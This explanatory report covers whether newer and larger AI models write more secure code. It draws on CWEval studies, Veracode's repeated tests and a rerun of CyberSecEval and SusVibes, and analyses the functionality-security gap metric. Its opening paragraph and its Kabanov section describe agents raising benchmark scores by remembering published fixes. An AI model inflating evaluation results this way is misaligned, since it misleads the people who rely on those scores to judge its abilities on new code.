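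Compagna acknowledges that remembering a known fix is not necessarily wrong in ordinary work, since human programmers do the same. But it inflates a score meant to predict how an agent will handle new code. The corrected scores may still be too high, because a remembered fix is hard to detect when the agent rewrites it in its own words. Memory could also lower the scores, as on CyberSecEval, if a model has learned the vulnerable versions instead.

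## Whether newer and larger models write safer code, 2025 to 2026

A ranking like the Agent Security League compares agents at one point in time, so researchers have to give several generations of models the same test to see whether they are improving. Two academic groups published such studies in 2026, and the security company Veracode has repeated its own test since July 2025.

The idea that better models write safer code combines three claims: that newer models write safer code, that larger models do, and that models better at coding do. Each could be true without the others. In 2023, Meta claimed that models better at coding write less secure code, and by 2024 it was describing the same pattern in terms of model size.

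### Measuring change between versions

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, introduced the functionality-security gap and the conditional vulnerability rate to follow models from one version to the next. Suppose a model writes n programs, of which p work and b both work and pass the security tests. Then:

functionality-security gap = p/n − b/n

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) ÷ p

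Researchers also calculate the gap for several attempts at the same task. The chance that at least one of k attempts works is

1 − C(n − p, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Putting b in place of p gives the chance that at least one attempt is both working and secure. The gap is the difference between the two, averaged over all tasks. Suppose that 90 of 100 programs for a task work but only 2 are also secure. With one attempt the gap is 90 − 2 = 88 points. With fifty attempts, a working program is certain and the chance of a secure one is 75%, so the gap is only 25 points. A developer who accepts the first answer should look at the gap for one attempt. The gap for fifty attempts shows how often a model that can solve a task fails to find any secure solution.

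### Newer models against older ones

Cannavale and colleagues tested four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama on CWEval, the set of 119 single-function tasks with functional and security tests. They collected ten programs per task from each model and calculated the gap over those ten attempts. Among the newest versions tested, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25 points for Llama 4 Scout.

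They concluded that security lags behind functionality and called the improvement in the GPT and Claude models marginal, at about 5 points. But that figure matches only the first upgrade in each family. From the first version to the fourth, the gap between the working rate and the secure-and-working rate narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude. The secure-and-working rate therefore rose faster than the working rate, so "smarter, but not safer" describes these two families poorly. It describes Llama better, because Llama's gap didn't change significantly.

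In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a larger study with the same tasks. They tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family, and collected 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in all. The prompts contained no security reminder. In every family, the newest flagship had a higher secure-and-working rate than the first one tested, but none had closed the gap. With one attempt, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

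| Family | First and newest flagship tested | Gap narrowed by, one attempt | Gap narrowed by, fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 17.5 points | 14.8 points |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), V4 Pro (April 2026) | 9.4 | 16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 (December 2025), M3 (June 2026) | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 (April 2025), Qwen 3.5 (February 2026) | 5.0 | 3.3 (may be chance) |
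| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 (July 2025), GLM 5.2 (June 2026) | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (November 2025), Kimi K2.7 Code (June 2026) | 3.7 | no clear change |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 2.7 (may be chance) | 10.7 |

The families cover different periods, from about six months for MiniMax to more than two years for OpenAI, so the table doesn't show which developer is improving fastest. Progress was uneven. All of the narrowing in OpenAI's gap came with GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released eleven months later, had a gap about 3 points wider than GPT-5's. With fifty attempts, the middle releases of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than their first releases.

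GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, reasons before it answers, which may explain part of OpenAI's improvement. Reasoning can't explain the whole trend, though. Cannavale and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning and still found a much narrower gap than for GPT-4 Turbo, and all the DeepSeek models in the Bochum study answered without reasoning.

Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because CWEval was public before most of these models appeared. But a model that had memorized its published secure solutions would avoid all the weaknesses in the test, and no model came close to doing so.

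### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Google's gap for one attempt narrowed only slightly in two years, from about 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over the same period, the share of attempts that produced working code rose from 69% to 94%. The table converts these figures into results per 100 programs.

| Per 100 programs | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
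| Working and secure | 38 | 66 |
| Working but insecure | 31 | 28 |
| Broken | 31 | 6 |
| Insecure share of the working programs | 44% | 30% |

The newer model wrote 28 more secure, working programs per 100 than the older one. Its gap barely changed because it also wrote 25 fewer broken programs, and broken programs don't add to the gap. If a developer discards broken code and tries again, about 44 of every 100 working programs from the older model would be insecure, compared with about 30 from the newer one. The newer model is clearly safer for that developer, but little has changed for someone who counts the insecure programs in a fixed number of answers.

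The conditional vulnerability rate is also flawed, because the newer model solves tasks that the older one couldn't, so the two models' rates cover different sets of tasks. If the additional tasks are harder to solve securely, the rate will understate the improvement. The secure-and-working rate avoids this problem because it covers every task, but it rises even when a model only gets better at writing working code. All three are best read together.

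### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

No model family improved much on two weaknesses. In log injection (CWE-117), a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, which lets the user forge entries. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) is the same omission in the headers a web server sends with a page. Both studies found that, for almost every model, nearly all working programs for these tasks were insecure. The main exception was GPT-5, which avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but OpenAI's next release lost part of that gain.

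The models probably don't treat a log or a header as something that needs protection unless the prompt mentions it. Lack of skill is an unlikely cause, because the secure version of these programs needs only one extra step.

Other weaknesses returned after earlier versions had avoided them. Cannavale and colleagues found that reading beyond the end of a memory buffer (CWE-125) appeared in 0% of working programs from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 100% of those from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute this to the newer models' more elaborate handling of memory. Santos de Moura and colleagues also saw this weakness reappear in OpenAI's newest models, and found a related change in the flagships of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For one task, the older models wrote a plain text search, while the newer ones accepted complex search patterns, which a hostile user can make extremely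 slow to process (CWE-400).

Here the newer code does more than the old, and the added functionality creates the weakness. This gives some support to Meta's suspicion that more capable models can write less safe code, though only for particular tasks. CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so a jump from 0% to 100% may reflect a single function.

The programming language and its libraries also greatly affected security. When programs had to load structured data from an untrusted source (CWE-502), 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the working JavaScript ones. The Python prompt included an import of an unsafe loading tool, which most programs then used, while the JavaScript tool was safe by default. Similarly, in the 2021 Copilot study, adding safe or unsafe code elsewhere in the file largely determined whether Copilot's code was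 safe.

C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models. Using CodeQL's default rules, Cicalese and colleagues had found weaknesses in only about 1% of C programs. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast makes it more likely that those rules missed most of the weaknesses.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap narrowed for both proprietary families but not for Llama, an open-weight family, meaning that anyone can download the trained models. They interpreted this as stagnation among open-weight models in general, but Llama was the only open-weight family they tested. The last Llama model they tested was Llama 4 Scout, which they chose over a much larger version because they had limited computing power.

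All five open-weight families in the Bochum study narrowed their gaps significantly with one attempt. DeepSeek also matched OpenAI with fifty attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, had a gap of 28 points, close to the 30 points that Cannavale and colleagues measured for Llama 4 Scout with one attempt.

Results for individual weaknesses don't divide neatly between proprietary and open-weight models either. DeepSeek and MiniMax greatly reduced cross-site scripting, but nearly all of Qwen's working programs for those tasks remained insecure. Santos de Moura and colleagues found only one weakness, faulty checking of cryptographic signatures (CWE-347), on which the proprietary families improved and the open-weight ones didn't. The five families are good evidence against a general rule about open weights, and Llama's results probably have more to do with Llama itself than with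 its weights being open.

### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode's series covers more recent models, but its method is weaker. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing it, with no reminder about security, and static analysis checks the code for the weakness. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the analysis doesn't find the weakness. Nearly all the code compiles, but the pass rate doesn't depend on whether the function works as described.

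Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that 45% of tasks produced insecure code in the first edition of Veracode's report, which covered more than 100 models, so the average pass rate was 55%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the rate at 56% in July 2026. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain, to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%.

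The software developer Vonk (2026) compared the October figures with those from July in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The last two rows below show that the pass rates for the four weaknesses, taken together, don't match the headline.

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
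| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four | 49% | 50% |
| Headline average | 56% | 62% |

Veracode's headline figure rose by 6 points while the average of the four weaknesses rose by about 1, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have weighted the categories differently or used different numbers of tasks. But with five tasks per combination, each weakness has 20 tasks, so the four rates should average to the headline figure. The figures by weakness may instead cover a wider set of models.

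The set of models also changed, from 11 in July to 18 in October. If the second set contained a larger share of flagships, the average would have risen even without any progress between generations. The top score, a useful check on this, has risen by one point since October 2025, which is less than one task out of 80. Veracode's October announcement described 68% as the previous high, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 a year earlier.

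Veracode sells code scanners, so it benefits when readers believe that generated code needs scanning. Its results on log injection match those of the independent studies, and models also did very poorly on this weakness in CWEval. Veracode's explanation, as Vonk reports it, is that a model must follow data through a whole application to avoid the weakness. That can't be the full explanation, because models failed in CWEval, where each task is a single function with little data flow to follow.

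The two tests gave very different results for cross-site scripting. None of the working programs that OpenAI's newest flagship wrote in the Bochum study had this weakness, while the average pass rate on Veracode's tasks was 18%. The models and tasks differed, and static analysis may flag code that an attack couldn't exploit, so neither result shows how common the weakness is in general.

### Larger models and better coders

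Santos de Moura and colleagues compared flagship models with compact models from the same or a neighbouring release. They compared each of eleven pairs twice, with one attempt and with fifty. The gaps didn't differ significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons, and the flagship had the narrower gap in 8 of the other 9. The flagships have a modest advantage overall, though with 119 tasks the study could easily have missed differences of a few points.

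The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, a compact model whose gap with one attempt was about 5 points narrower than that of the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models had the same secure-and-working rate, and Flash's gap was narrower because it wrote fewer working programs. Flash is also six months newer than Pro, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age.

A weaker model can also have a similar gap. GLM 4.7 Flash, with 30 billion parameters, had almost the same gap as the 355-billion-parameter GLM 4.7, but only because it wrote fewer working programs and fewer secure ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a clearer example of a smaller model writing less secure code. It produced working code nearly as often as the much larger V4 Pro, but its gap was 6 points wider, a difference developers would not see if they compared only how often the code worked.

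Newer compact models can also write less secure code than the ones they replace. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined in detail.

Veracode found in July 2026 that model size had almost no effect. Models with more than 100 billion parameters passed 53% of the time, while medium and small models each passed 51%. In October, according to Vonk, large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%. All three July figures are below the overall average of 56%, so the three groups can't cover exactly the same models as that average. Veracode may have left out models whose developers don't disclose their size, which would exclude many of the strongest. Both sources suggest that choosing a larger model brings little extra security, and neither supports the claim that larger models write less secure code.

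Coding ability is also a poor guide to how secure a model's code will be. In Veracode's July edition, models specialised for coding passed 51% of the time, and general-purpose models passed 52%. On CWEval, the code-specialised Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of the 16 weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code 94% of the time but still had the widest gap among the newest flagships. However, Google's and OpenAI's flagships became both better at coding and safer over the same period, the opposite of the pattern Meta described in 2023.

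### The Weather Report's rerun of older benchmarks

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a rerun of CyberSecEval and SusVibes, the benchmark in which agents add features to existing software. He tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and funded the study. The company says in its summary that Kabanov's organisation kept full control over the design and conclusions.

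Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the newer models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. These rates probably come from SusVibes, since the original CyberSecEval has no functional tests.

The published summaries disagree on what the security result of 24% to 36% measures. Lagonsin gives it as the share of all answers that were both working and secure, while Checkmarx gives it as the share of working code that was secure. The difference is small because nearly all the code worked. If Checkmarx is right, between 20% and 34% of all answers were both working and secure. Under either definition, most of the working code was insecure.

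If the security figures also come from SusVibes, they suggest substantial progress since the original study, in which the best agent's code was both secure and working 11.8% of the time. But that agent used different software, and models may have raised the newer scores by remembering fixes, as they did in Endor Labs' ranking.

Kabanov also found that general security reminders and the highest reasoning setting did little to make the same models' code safer. In Veracode's July results, reasoning models did better than others, at 56% against 51%, but this compared different models, so it doesn't show how additional reasoning affects any one model.

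Kabanov got more secure code by combining threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a feature before building it, with a review of the result. The combination also used more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. Zhao and colleagues had tried something similar to threat modelling without the review, by asking their agent to identify the likely weaknesses itself. This helped only slightly, so the review may account for much of the benefit Kabanov found.
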